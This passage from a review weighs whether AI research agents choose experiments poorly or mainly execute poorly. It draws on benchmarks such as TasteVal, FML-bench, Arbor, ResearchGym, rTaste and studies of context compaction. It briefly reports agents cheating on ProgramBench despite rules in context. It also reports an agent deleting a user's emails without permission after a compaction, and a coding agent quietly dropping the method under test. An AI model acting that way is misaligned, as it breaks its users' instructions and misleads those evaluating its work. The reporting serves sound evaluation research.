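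Prediction error here is the size of the miss divided by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next, so missing by 1 point when scores typically change by 2 gives an error of 0.5. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model again gives slightly different results. Models have got about halfway from 0.61 to 0.21. The best models at choosing experiments therefore still make substantial errors in predicting results, but they can do well in TasteVal because they can run a couple of dozen experiments and learn from each one.

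Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5 with web search to classify 540 of the models' chosen final solutions by novelty. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" ones combined published methods, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one published method. "Invented" solutions had at least one structural component that didn't exist in the literature.

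None of the 540 experiments counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 more from the most successful runs. None of the human experts' final solutions counted as invented either. Of those, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, but there were so few human runs that the 8% is only about two solutions.

Most model runs with a compute multiplier above 0.5 produced composed solutions, while most of the less efficient runs produced tuned ones. Modified solutions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models seem to have improved partly by moving from adjusting settings to combining methods. The experts also mostly combined methods. In METR's NanoGPT contest, by contrast, people made bolder changes than agents. TasteVal can't show whether people are better at inventing methods, because nobody invented one within 40 GPU-hours.

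### Where the experts were better

Jaffe and Sherburn read some of the logs and found that the models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Two training runs with the same settings can give different scores because they start from different random numbers. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any one-off improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with new random numbers.

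The experts were also quicker to give up on an experiment. In their best runs, they cancelled about 11% of their proposals, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than 3%, usually because of a bug. The experts typically tested one change at a time, whereas Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to drop a bad idea halfway.

Despite these habits, Fable 5.1 roughly matched the best experts overall, but the habits may do less harm in TasteVal than in most research. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little random variation in the scoring, and each new score gives the Researcher another chance to notice a mistake. In a project with noisier results and no score, a false conclusion could misdirect all the later work. The failures in the shadow evaluations look like the same weakness with more serious consequences.

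### What is left of the gap

TasteVal is strong evidence against the idea that current agents are generally bad at choosing experiments. On tasks with quick feedback, the best model did better than the best of about three experts. Better coding can't explain this advantage, because everyone used the same Coder. The choice of human baseline is also an unlikely explanation, since using the best human attempt favours the humans.

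TasteVal provides one term in the gap formula, the difference between the agent and humans at one kind of choosing. This difference is positive for Opus 5.5, so a crossover, with agents ahead at executing but behind at choosing, is unlikely on these tasks. TasteVal has no human score for coding, so agents could be even further ahead there. That would still be a gap by the formula, but calling it poor research taste would be misleading.

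Opus 4.8 is the most useful model for comparing TasteVal with the shadow evaluations because it took part in both. In TasteVal it was about level with the best experts, with a performance multiplier of 1.01, but in the shadow evaluations expert reviewers rejected both of its papers. One likely reason for the difference is that the score in TasteVal shows when an approach has stopped working. Another is that TasteVal's rules require the Researcher to use the whole GPU budget, while agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves when to stop exploring, and they stopped early. TasteVal tests some course correction, such as dropping an experiment or changing method, but not deciding when the evidence is good enough.

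The tasks may also suit agents better than frontier research does. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, one GPU is enough, and agents don't have to coordinate with anyone. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge these limits. They built all the tasks themselves and keep them private, so outsiders can't rerun the benchmark or check how representative it is.

Three forecasters from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, supported the design. Their model of AI progress depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves, so they had a stake in the subject, as did some of the sceptics behind the shadow evaluations. Because a program calculated the scores, the forecasters' beliefs could influence the results less than in a study where people judge papers, but those beliefs could still have affected the choice of what to measure.

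Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI systems are more likely to become able to build their own successors in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he based this partly on TasteVal results and partly on recent results in mathematics. By contrast, Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot, based on early evidence from a different test, InnovationEval.

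When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their rate of progress into the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI research accelerate with each doubling rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that problem choice improves as fast as experiment choice, but every Researcher in TasteVal, human or AI, started with a problem someone else had chosen.

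## Experiments that change the scaffold or the budget

Opus 4.8 did well in TasteVal but badly in the shadow evaluations, and the rules and software around it may partly explain the difference. A clean test would keep the same model and change only the scaffold or the budget. The Codex rerun was not a clean test because it also changed the model.

### How a scaffold can prevent planning

In the arithmetic project, suppose that making the model read one digit at a time lowers the score by 2 percentage points at first but raises it by 15 once the training data contain longer sums. A greedy loop such as autoresearch, which keeps only changes that raise the score immediately, would discard this change after its first test, so the agent would never get the 15-point gain. An observer might blame the agent for failing to see the change's potential, but the same loop would have discarded it with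 any model.

Other features can do similar damage. A one-hour limit rules out a two-hour experiment, however informative. A scaffold that builds everything on the first working solution steers the agent towards small changes to that solution. Without a record of rejected hypotheses, an agent may test them again or forget why they failed. Without a step for reading the literature, it may use its budget on something others have already tried. If nothing prompts the agent to continue, an early stop looks like a decision that the work was good enough.

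### Different search strategies, same model

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran GPT-5.4 with six search strategies on 18 machine-learning research tasks. The agent started from working code and could test 100 changes. All six strategies used the same simple code editor, so they differed only in how the agent came up with ideas, picked the next one and remembered earlier results. That makes this close to a pure test of experiment choice. Zou and colleagues measured success on hidden test data:

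improvement = max(0, (agent's score − starting score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

After seeing the results, the researchers built a seventh strategy, AdaptiveSearch. It works greedily until progress stops, then develops several of its best earlier versions in turn.

| Strategy | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch (greedy, then branching) | 0.208 |
| AI Scientist v2 (tree search in four stages) | 0.193 |
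| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.192 |
| AIDE (tree search) | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary search) | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 (separate ideas in parallel) | 0.132 |
| AIRA (Monte Carlo tree search) | 0.132 |

The best of the original six scaffolds achieved 46% more improvement than the worst, so the scaffold affected how well the same model chose. On average, though, the simplest loop, which searches greedily, did as well as the most elaborate tree search. Results differed widely between tasks. On a task about learning image features without labels, Autoresearch barely improved on the starting code (0.003), while AI Scientist v2 gained 0.113. On a privacy task, Autoresearch gained 0.575 and AIRA only 0.011. Zou and colleagues think greedy search works when many small changes help and stalls when few do, although they sorted the tasks into these two groups after seeing the results.

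AdaptiveSearch beat the plain greedy loop by only 0.016, on the same tasks that had inspired it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), which added another hand-built agent to the comparison, found that the margins between the leading agents were small compared with the random variation between runs. Zou and colleagues may also have underestimated some strategies, because they removed the code editors and other tools that the agents normally use.

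The effect of search strategy also depends on the rest of the scaffold. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) varied both the search strategy and the operators, which are the steps that create or modify a solution. The best combination won medals in 47.7% of attempts on MLE-bench lite, a 22-competition subset of MLE-bench, up from a previous best of 39.6%. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), more advanced search strategies add little when the agent uses AIDE's operators. Operators usually include debugging, so the higher medal rate may partly reflect better execution.

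Slow experiments can make a good strategy look bad. *AIRA_2* (2026) points out that training a model for an MLE-bench competition can take hours, so an agent that runs one experiment at a time completes too few for a tree search to help. The paper also warns that unreliable validation scores mislead even a perfect search.

### More varied ideas

A scaffold can also narrow the range of ideas a model considers. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, examined 11,000 MLE-bench runs by six models. When OpenAI's o3 ran in AIDE, 70% of its first ideas were boosted decision trees or convolutional networks. When it ran in AIRA-greedy, another greedy scaffold, it took four kinds of model to reach about the same share.

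Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety by entropy:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of first ideas that use the i-th kind of model. An agent that used eight kinds equally often would score 3, and one that used 16 would score 4. Across runs, variety had a correlation of 0.57 with the medal rate. Much of this could simply reflect better models having more ideas, because the runs fell into two clusters, with three stronger models in one and three weaker models in the other.

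The researchers tested whether variety itself matters by instructing DeepSeek R1 on MLE-bench lite to propose either different ideas of increasing complexity or similar ideas. The model did worse when told to propose similar ideas. A prompt can therefore suppress useful exploration, but this one was designed to, and the experiment didn't measure how much ordinary scaffolds suppress it.

Zou and colleagues found no relation between variety and results (a correlation of 0.01). They measured variety by counting clusters of similar code over a whole run, whereas Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the first five ideas, so both findings could be right. An agent may benefit from considering several approaches at first and then concentrating on one. Zou and colleagues did find slightly better results when agents moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions.

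More reasoning can make ideas more varied without improving their ratings. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* compared over 300,000 research ideas from three models. Going from low to high reasoning effort put the ideas 13–36% further apart, but AI judges' ratings of originality, feasibility and clarity did not change. In TasteVal, however, where experiments tested the ideas, more reasoning was associated with better choices.

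### A tree of hypotheses

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Arbor, a scaffold that keeps a record of what the agent has rejected and why. A long-running coordinator maintains a tree of hypotheses, with broad directions near the root and specific changes at the tips. In each cycle, it reads the tree, proposes new hypotheses and sends some to short-lived executors, which write and test the code. An executor may fix its code but not swap its hypothesis for an easier one. The coordinator then records the result and a lesson from it, updates the lessons higher up the tree, and drops or extends directions accordingly.

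Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with Claude Code on six tasks. Both ran Opus 4.6 for up to 48 hours, in modes that kept them from stopping early.

| Task | Start | Claude Code | Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to train a small language model (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Final error of a small language model (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Command-line tasks solved by an agent | 69.8% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
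| Web-research questions answered by an agent | 45.3% | 53.3% | 67.7% |
| Generating questions for search agents | 5.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Generating mathematics problems | 1.0 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

The last two scores are the percentage of problems that a strong model solves within four attempts minus the percentage it solves on the first.

Arbor won on every task, but luck can inflate its score because it replaces its current best version only when a new one does better on the test that also provides the final score. On the 300 web-research questions, chance alone moves a score by roughly 3 percentage points, and the luckiest of 20 equally good versions would gain about 5, which is too little to explain Arbor's 14-point lead. On the 53 command-line tasks, Arbor leads by only three tasks, which could be luck.

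The web-research run also gives some evidence of better course correction. Arbor began by making the agent check its answers more strictly, which helped a little. It then found in tests that stricter checking rarely recovers an answer that no search has found, so it switched to running several independent searches and pooling their evidence. The resulting software also did better on two sets of questions not used in the run, although one improvement was within the margin of error.

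Jin and colleagues then removed parts of Arbor and ran it on the 22 competitions in MLE-bench lite. The full version won medals in 18 competitions, the version without the tree in 14, and the version that kept the tree but didn't pass lessons up it in 12. All three versions produced a valid submission every time, so the difference probably comes from what the agent chose to try. But with only 22 competitions, a drop of four could easily be due to chance.

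A better scaffold can also raise scores on tests that are usually thought to measure execution. In the MLE-bench lite results that Jin and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Flash won medals in 45.5% of attempts with the AIDE scaffold, 77.3% with LoongFlow and 81.8% with Arbor. AIDE and LoongFlow produced valid submissions equally often, so crashes don't explain the difference between their scores. Replacing AIDE would make this model look better at both choosing and executing, so the gap between those two skills might not shrink.

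Arbor was less useful when a task needed a new way of looking at the problem. Its lead over Claude Code was tiny on the task of reducing a language model's error. On that task, Arbor tested 150 hypotheses and concluded that adjusting one setting at a time no longer helped and that it needed a bigger change. Jin and colleagues say that identifying that change still depended on prior judgment, which the tree couldn't generate.

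### A low score that partly reflected the clock

*AutoDataBench*, in which Kimi K3 scored much higher with 180 minutes than with 45, shows how a short budget can imitate poor judgment. The agent reads records of another model attempting a task, then writes a new task that should provoke the same behaviours. Three factors make up the score:

score = free of serious defects (0 or 1) × suitable difficulty (0 or 1) × coverage of the behaviours (0 to 1)

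The difficulty is suitable if the other model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts.

With 45 minutes, only 21.3% of Kimi K3's tasks were suitably difficult. Of those, 90% were free of serious defects, and the usable ones had an average coverage score of 0.967. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the agent builds good tasks but judges difficulty poorly, much like the claimed gap between carrying out research and choosing its direction.

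With 180 minutes, the score was 0.541. Because no factor in the score can exceed 1, at least about 54% of the tasks must have had a suitable difficulty. The agent has to try its drafts on the other model to find out how hard they are, and 45 minutes may not be enough if each attempt is slow.

The budget was only part of the problem. The longer runs also used maximum reasoning effort, so the researchers claim the improvement is real but don't claim that the extra time caused all of it. They also saw habits in all five agents that would waste time under any limit, such as making one large edit after a single trial and delivering the result untested. Kimi K3 used only 139 of its 180 minutes on average, even though many of its tasks were still unusable.

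The longer budget made each run more likely to succeed, but it didn't make usable tasks cheaper to find. A usable task cost $11.88 in the short runs and $12.62 in the long ones, so spending the same money on several short runs would have produced about as many usable tasks.

### A crash mistaken for a bad idea

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". When the agent investigated further, it found that its code was building a large matrix it didn't need. After it replaced the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

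If the agent had stopped at the crash, it would have recorded a good direction as a failure in its notes, and a reader would have blamed its research taste, although the trouble began with wasteful code. The agent's conclusion was still poor, because one crash is weak evidence against a method. Either skill could have saved the idea, since better programming would have avoided the crash and better judgment would have led the agent to investigate it. An evaluator who counts the whole episode as bad judgment makes the gap between the two skills look too big. A fairer test would be to repair the code, give the agent the new result and see whether it returns to the idea.

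Zimmer and colleagues saw agents put other good ideas at risk in similar ways. The agents skipped approaches that "would take too long to implement", although writing the code typically took them less than a minute, and they gave up on ideas that had failed only on toy problems. They also stopped to ask whether to continue when the plan still listed experiments to run. The researchers wrote ten rules to prevent such failures, including one that agents should treat a crash as a bug and fix it before moving on.

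With these rules, one agent worked for more than 20 hours on a method for training language models. It ran over 40 experiments, changing one thing at a time, and reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 5% compared with a strong existing method. But the researchers had supplied the question and the starting code. They also report no matching run without the rules, so we don't know how much the rules helped. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) suggests further changes, such as reserving part of the budget for ambitious hypotheses, but doesn't test them.

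### What would settle the matter

A model that chooses research directions badly with ten scaffolds might still choose well with an eleventh. Programs can now search for better agent designs automatically, as in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, but they can't try every possible design. Repeated failure makes under-elicitation less likely, especially if the scaffolds differ a lot and their builders were trying hard to succeed, but it can't rule it out.

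The opposite danger is a scaffold that replaces the model's own choices. An instruction to write down every failed experiment leaves the decisions to the model. AdaptiveSearch's rule for abandoning greedy search removes one of them, since people decided in advance when the agent should change its approach. A prompt that names the right hypothesis removes nearly all of them. If such a scaffold improves the results, the model may still choose as badly as before.

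One way to test whether a model chooses well among its own proposals is to keep the scaffold but pick among them at random. If random picks do just as well, the gains come from the search, and the model's judgment in picking adds nothing. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a related control. A coding agent can ask a separate adviser for ideas, but in the control condition the adviser always replies "Keep improving the performance of your solution." Comparing results with the real adviser and the control separates the value of the ideas from the value of a prompt to continue.

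None of these experiments can settle whether a scaffold creates the gap between agents and people, because no human researchers chose experiments under the same conditions. The controlled experiments also gave the agent a measurable goal, which the shadow evaluations did not.

A decisive test of a particular model, say Opus 4.8, would need new questions with no score to follow. Builders would develop a scaffold on other projects and freeze it before seeing these questions, so that it couldn't contain the answers. The model would then work on the questions with its old scaffold and again with the new one. Human researchers would get the same time, records and coding help. Judges would grade everyone's choices of direction separately from their execution, without knowing who had produced what.

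If the new scaffold raised the model's rank for choosing to match its rank for executing, and the random-pick control did clearly worse, the original gap came from under-elicitation. One such result would be enough to show this, provided others could repeat it. If several teams tried very different scaffolds and larger budgets and the model still ranked far lower for choosing, it would be sensible to conclude that the gap is real for that model, though a later scaffold could overturn that conclusion by closing the gap.

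## Records of long runs: losing the thread or choosing badly

An agent takes days to follow through on a choice of research direction. In that time, the scaffold may compact the agent's context repeatedly, the agent may lose track of early instructions, and small mistakes may accumulate. Many tests of execution last only a few hours, so agents finish them before most of this happens. An agent that is equally good at choosing and coding could therefore look bad at choosing only because the test of choosing ran longer.

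### How small errors add up

Suppose a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the project. Then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at every step gets through a 20-step coding test about 82% of the time, but a 200-step research project only about 13% of the time.

Real agents depart from this formula because they notice and repair errors:

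chance of success = (1 − error rate × share of errors left unrepaired)ⁿ

If an agent with a 1% error rate per step repairs nine errors out of ten, its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. But rejecting a good hypothesis doesn't cause a crash, so mistakes in judgment probably go unrepaired for longer than mistakes in code.

Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were still in the context. Keeping only the latest turns in the context helped, but that works only if no step depends on much earlier ones, which rules out most research. Telling the models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead saved matching copies of the agent's context and files, so the agent could return to an earlier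 point knowing what had gone wrong. Agents then completed more long engineering tasks, which suggests some of their failures came from damage they couldn't undo.

### Four attempts at a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a finished paper. Six agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divided up the work of proposing ideas, turning them into hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating the results, revising the project when it failed and outlining the paper. Claude Code wrote and ran the programs and drafted the text. All the agents shared one folder of files. Each idea combined two existing papers, and people chose the final four after consulting those papers' authors.

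Three attempts failed. The first was about cooperating with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The coding model kept returning to an abandoned software library and produced only a skeleton of the method. The second combined a model of an unpredictable environment with a planner that searches ahead. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler standard method, which removed the idea being tested. The third needed a working copy of an existing system, Dreamer, for comparison. The agent's version received zeros instead of real rewards and scored 95% below established results, so the comparison was meaningless.

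The fourth attempt tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. It sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. When this didn't work, the revision agent changed the research question to why the method had failed. The finished paper reports that the detector missed 85–98% of jailbreaks, mainly because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector classified that consistency as safe behaviour. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

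That was a better course correction than the TabPFN agent made in the shadow evaluations, because the new question led to an explanation of the failure. But people had picked this idea because it looked easy to carry out. They also had to point out meaningless outputs that the evaluation agent had missed, and tone down the paper's claims. In the other attempts, people usually ended failing experiments themselves, so the revision agent seldom got to respond to the failures.

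Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures. The last column of the table sorts them roughly into memory, execution and taste.

| Failure | Example | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of earlier work | Inventing settings instead of using those in the plan | Memory |
| Falling back on habits from training | Installing an outdated library against instructions | Execution |
| Drifting to a simpler method | Dropping the search when training was slow | Execution and course correction |
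| Declaring success too early | Claiming to match a baseline that was itself broken | Taste |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Choosing a baseline that didn't suit the task | Taste |
| Weak experimental design | Running a test once, on a task too easy to tell methods apart | Taste |

The timing of the mistakes is more informative than the labels. Both world-model projects, the second and third attempts, had serious flaws before any long run began. One plan tested a hypothesis too simple to support a conclusion, and the other called for training Dreamer on stored data, although Dreamer has to learn by interacting with its environment. The agents made these choices while planning, so days of accumulated context can't explain them. When Claude Code replaced the search method, it announced the replacement as a "new strategy", so it hadn't simply forgotten the original method.

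Four ideas without controlled comparisons can't show how common each failure is. The models also date from 2025, and agents have since become steadier. According to AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue shared goals in public, agents from spring 2025 abandoned their goals, while those from the following winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks.

### Research with the answer removed

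Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, ran a more controlled test. They took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had beaten. The agent had to invent a method better than the older ones. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones.

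The main agent used GPT-5 and ran three times on each task, with 12 hours and $10 for model calls. It beat the strongest older method in one of 15 runs and on average produced valid results for 26.5% of a task's parts. The successful run, on explaining predictions about time series, scored 0.589 on one version of the measure, above the removed method's 0.463. But on the other version, the agent never beat the strongest older method.

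Scores usually stopped rising after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues connect this with agents losing track as their context filled up, but scores would also level off if an agent had run out of good ideas. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help, because the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried to separate bad ideas from bad execution by telling the agent the core idea of the removed method, without code or settings. This should have helped a lot if the agent's only problem was choosing poor hypotheses. None of the hinted runs reached the removed method's score, and the researchers conclude that execution was the bigger bottleneck. In a reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the right method accurately, but its data generator never produced anything, and it scored 71, compared with 4,102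 for the original.

This is evidence against the claimed gap, since the agent often failed even when given a good direction. But the hint may have helped more than this suggests. If missing results count as zero, hinted runs averaged 53% of the removed method's score, compared with 39% for ordinary runs. Hinted runs also completed 56% of the parts, about twice as many as ordinary runs. These figures seem to come from a single hinted run per task, so the improvement could be luck. A hint also supplies only the first idea, and the agent still has to notice that its generator is producing nothing.

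Garikaparthi and colleagues list seven recurring failures in long runs. Only the limit on context length is purely a matter of memory, although agents also lost track of what they had tried when they ran experiments in parallel. The other five were

- trusting weak hypotheses without basic checks
- adjusting settings when the approach itself needed changing
- changing several things at once, so that results weren't comparable
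- sticking with the first approach that ran
- managing time and computing power badly.

Some of these failures look like forgetfulness only until one reads the logs. In one run, Claude Code misread evidence that it had in its context. The training log stopped growing at 12:57, and that evening the agent checked the file at least six times and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. It decided that the output might be delayed and kept waiting for a program that had crashed.

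Comparing separate runs is another way to rule out forgetting, because each run starts with an empty context. On the task about learning new categories, Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs and found that all of them combined small trainable additions to the model with a penalty for changing whatever mattered for earlier categories. Lost context can't explain why every agent started with the same approach, but the supplied code might, because agents often followed the older methods in it.

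### What disappears when the context is full

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied how often agents lost context by changing how many tokens could accumulate before the agent had to replace its history with a summary (compaction). With a limit of 160,000 tokens, the OpenAI models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, compared with no more than about twice at 380,000.

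The newer models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored about the same at every limit on three PaperBench papers and on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program by studying its behaviour. On PaperBench, the score of the older GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest limit. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion, and each setting had only two runs per task.

Salle and colleagues attribute this resilience partly to the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can read its files and carry on. Information that exists only in the context is more easily lost. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating, and on average the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted about two. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build but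 36% of their instructions about how to work.

Compaction may erase the reasons behind a research decision just as easily, while the code survives on disk. It could therefore harm an agent's research decisions more than its programming. Salle and colleagues measured the finished work and which rules survived, but not the quality of research decisions.

Forgetting may not explain the cheating their study found on ProgramBench. Summaries did lose the rules, but the agents began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. Where forgetting is the problem, it may be fairly easy to fix. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails without permission after a compaction, although the user had told it to wait. A separate tool that extracted such instructions and stored them outside the summary preserved over 90% of them.

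### The same choice without the history

To help separate lost coherence from bad judgment, an evaluator could stop a run just before a bad decision and have a fresh copy of the model decide instead, using a complete and accurate summary. A person who knows the right answer may hint at it in the summary, while the original agent may repeat its own errors. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary tasks. It compacts successful runs partway through and tests whether the agent can still finish, which doesn't show whether it can choose a good direction.

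*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing research choices this way. Five models had to find good candidates in seven collections of known experimental results. In one collection, they looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few candidates and learned how well they worked. Two versions of the agent had a statistical tool that predicted how well untested candidates would work, but only one of them also had the full list of past results in its prompt.

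When the models could see the list of past results, they picked candidates close to those they had already tried. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning records but explored little. Without the list, they chose more uncertain candidates, and their choices better matched their stated intention to explore. The list held at most 100 results, so the models hadn't lost track of earlier ones, and seeing the history was enough to narrow their choices.

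However, the effect on results was mixed and too uncertain to call an improvement. An agent without the list may also have relied more on the tool, which recommends candidates. The experiment therefore shows that history changes what a model chooses, but not that models choose better without it. It also complicates the fresh-copy test, since a fresh copy given the complete record might make the same narrow choices as the original run.

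Akke and colleagues also measured whether the models clung to their first beliefs or reacted too strongly to new data. They compared how far beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the data removed:

excess movement = average movement of beliefs − average reduction in uncertainty

This averages zero for a rational learner. All the models had positive values, which means they overreacted. The same tendency might explain why the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped promising ideas after one early test, although the coauthors who suspected "epistemic lock-in" meant the opposite fault.

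Shortening the project is another way to test whether agents lose the thread or choose badly, although a shorter project may also be easier. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 did about as well against experts at 40 GPU-hours as at 10, so at least for that model, when it could see a score, long runs didn't noticeably worsen its choice of experiments. Models also rank proposed experiments poorly in some short tests, where they have no earlier work to forget.

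A third option is to let a second instance decide from the record. It would have neither the first instance's memory lapses nor its attachment to the plan, so an improvement wouldn't show which of the two had caused the trouble. In Trehan and Chopra's second attempt, a separate evaluation agent noticed that Claude Code had departed from the original method and that the test was too easy to be informative. The referees in the shadow evaluations also recognised many of the flaws. These cases suggest that models can spot a problem from outside a run when the agent inside it doesn't act on it, but they don't show that a second instance would choose a better direction.

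An experiment in AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* raised the same question by accident. The organisers asked agents running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Claude Opus to train a model to lead them. The agents chose a model so small that it could send chat messages but use no other tool. They never collected more than 89 training examples, although even simple behaviours usually need hundreds. After the organisers told them to use the most capable model available, they trained a copy of Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples. They then built a working dashboard over five days under its direction.

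This looks like decent engineering after poor choices. When asked what makes a good leader, fresh instances of three of the models gave answers that showed more thought than the agents' own design, and AI Village leaves open whether dozens of hours of running had changed the agents' preferences. But the fresh instances were answering a general question, and people also often describe good leadership better than they practise it. A proper test would have given the fresh instances the agents' records and asked them which model to train and on how much data.

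### Is staying on course part of judgment?

One view is that a fair test of judgment should exclude the effects of lost coherence. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long tasks to maintaining coherent progress, not to any single step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, argues that finishing such tasks depends less and less on the model and more on the software around it.

Memory and judgment are hard to separate completely, though, because deciding what to remember takes judgment. A good researcher on the arithmetic project would write "one short run, no effect, worth repeating", while a poor one would write "doesn't work". When a model writes its own summaries, poor judgment about what to record can later look like a memory failure. Evaluators can detect this by running the fresh-copy test twice, once with the agent's own notes and once with an accurate record. If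 the copy chooses well only with the accurate record, they should check whether the agent left out the important facts or the scaffold deleted them.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a stronger objection in *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”*. He argues that human scientists' experiments keep giving them hunches they can't fully put into words, while a model's weights stay fixed after training. An agent that relies on notes therefore keeps only what was written down. On this view, no summary can be complete, and a test that gives a fresh copy of the agent "the full record" leaves out part of what makes an experienced researcher's judgment good.

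Lee's argument is plausible for projects that last months, but it doesn't fit TasteVal well, where Opus 5.5 beat the best experts after days of experiments even though its weights stayed fixed. Hunches may matter more when there is no score to follow, or they may take longer than 67 hours of work to form. The distinction between memory and judgment matters little to someone handing an agent a three-month project, but predicting whether a better memory system would fix the agent's choices requires measuring the two separately. None of these studies has done that for open-ended research.

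## Tests of picking experiments and forecasting results

In a short test of choosing, the agent reads a paper or a few options, commits to a choice and stops, so it has little time to lose track of what it was doing. It has no results to work from, so it can't correct a poor choice by trial and error, as it can in MLE-bench or TasteVal. Short tests are also practical to repeat hundreds of times, while the shadow evaluations covered two questions. But they don't measure course correction, because the agent never has to respond to a result.

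### Five small experiments for every paper

In rTaste, Kanke tested which experiments agents propose, how well they predict the results and how well they rank their own proposals. The agents started from seven papers on language processing, all first published in August or September 2026, so they had little follow-up work to copy. The six models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of several copies.

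In every attempt, the agent had to produce five small experiments that would show whether a direction deserved more investment. It registered a threshold for each one. In the arithmetic project, for example, the threshold might be a rise of at least 5 percentage points in the share of correct four-digit sums. The agent then gave the probability of reaching each threshold and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

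A separate agent, running either Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then tried to build all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. It had one GPU for up to 45 minutes and didn't see the forecasts or the ranking. As in TasteVal, a model's bad coding couldn't make its good ideas look bad, and Kanke could also see the results of low-ranked experiments. All but three experiments produced a result.

Three models audited the results, and two models searched for earlier work on the same question. They judged 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) to be sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments by the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five by the two smaller models. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper with an idea that few researchers would have listed.

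The agents often had the same ideas. For each paper, Kanke asked all six models to list obvious follow-up experiments, and 44% of the agents' proposals matched something on those lists. For a paper about faster text generation, all eight attempts by the larger models began with the same check of the paper's argument that its method was correct. But the models differed a lot, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper.

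### How the agents ranked their own proposals

The agents' first choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets of five, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, Kanke found no evidence that the agents did better than always picking the experiment they had written first. The difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. In 47% of sets, the agents' first choice was the experiment they had written first. Their first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

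A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, picked the auditors' favourite about as often as the agent did. The agent's poor ranking is therefore probably not due to an overloaded memory or a bias toward its own work.

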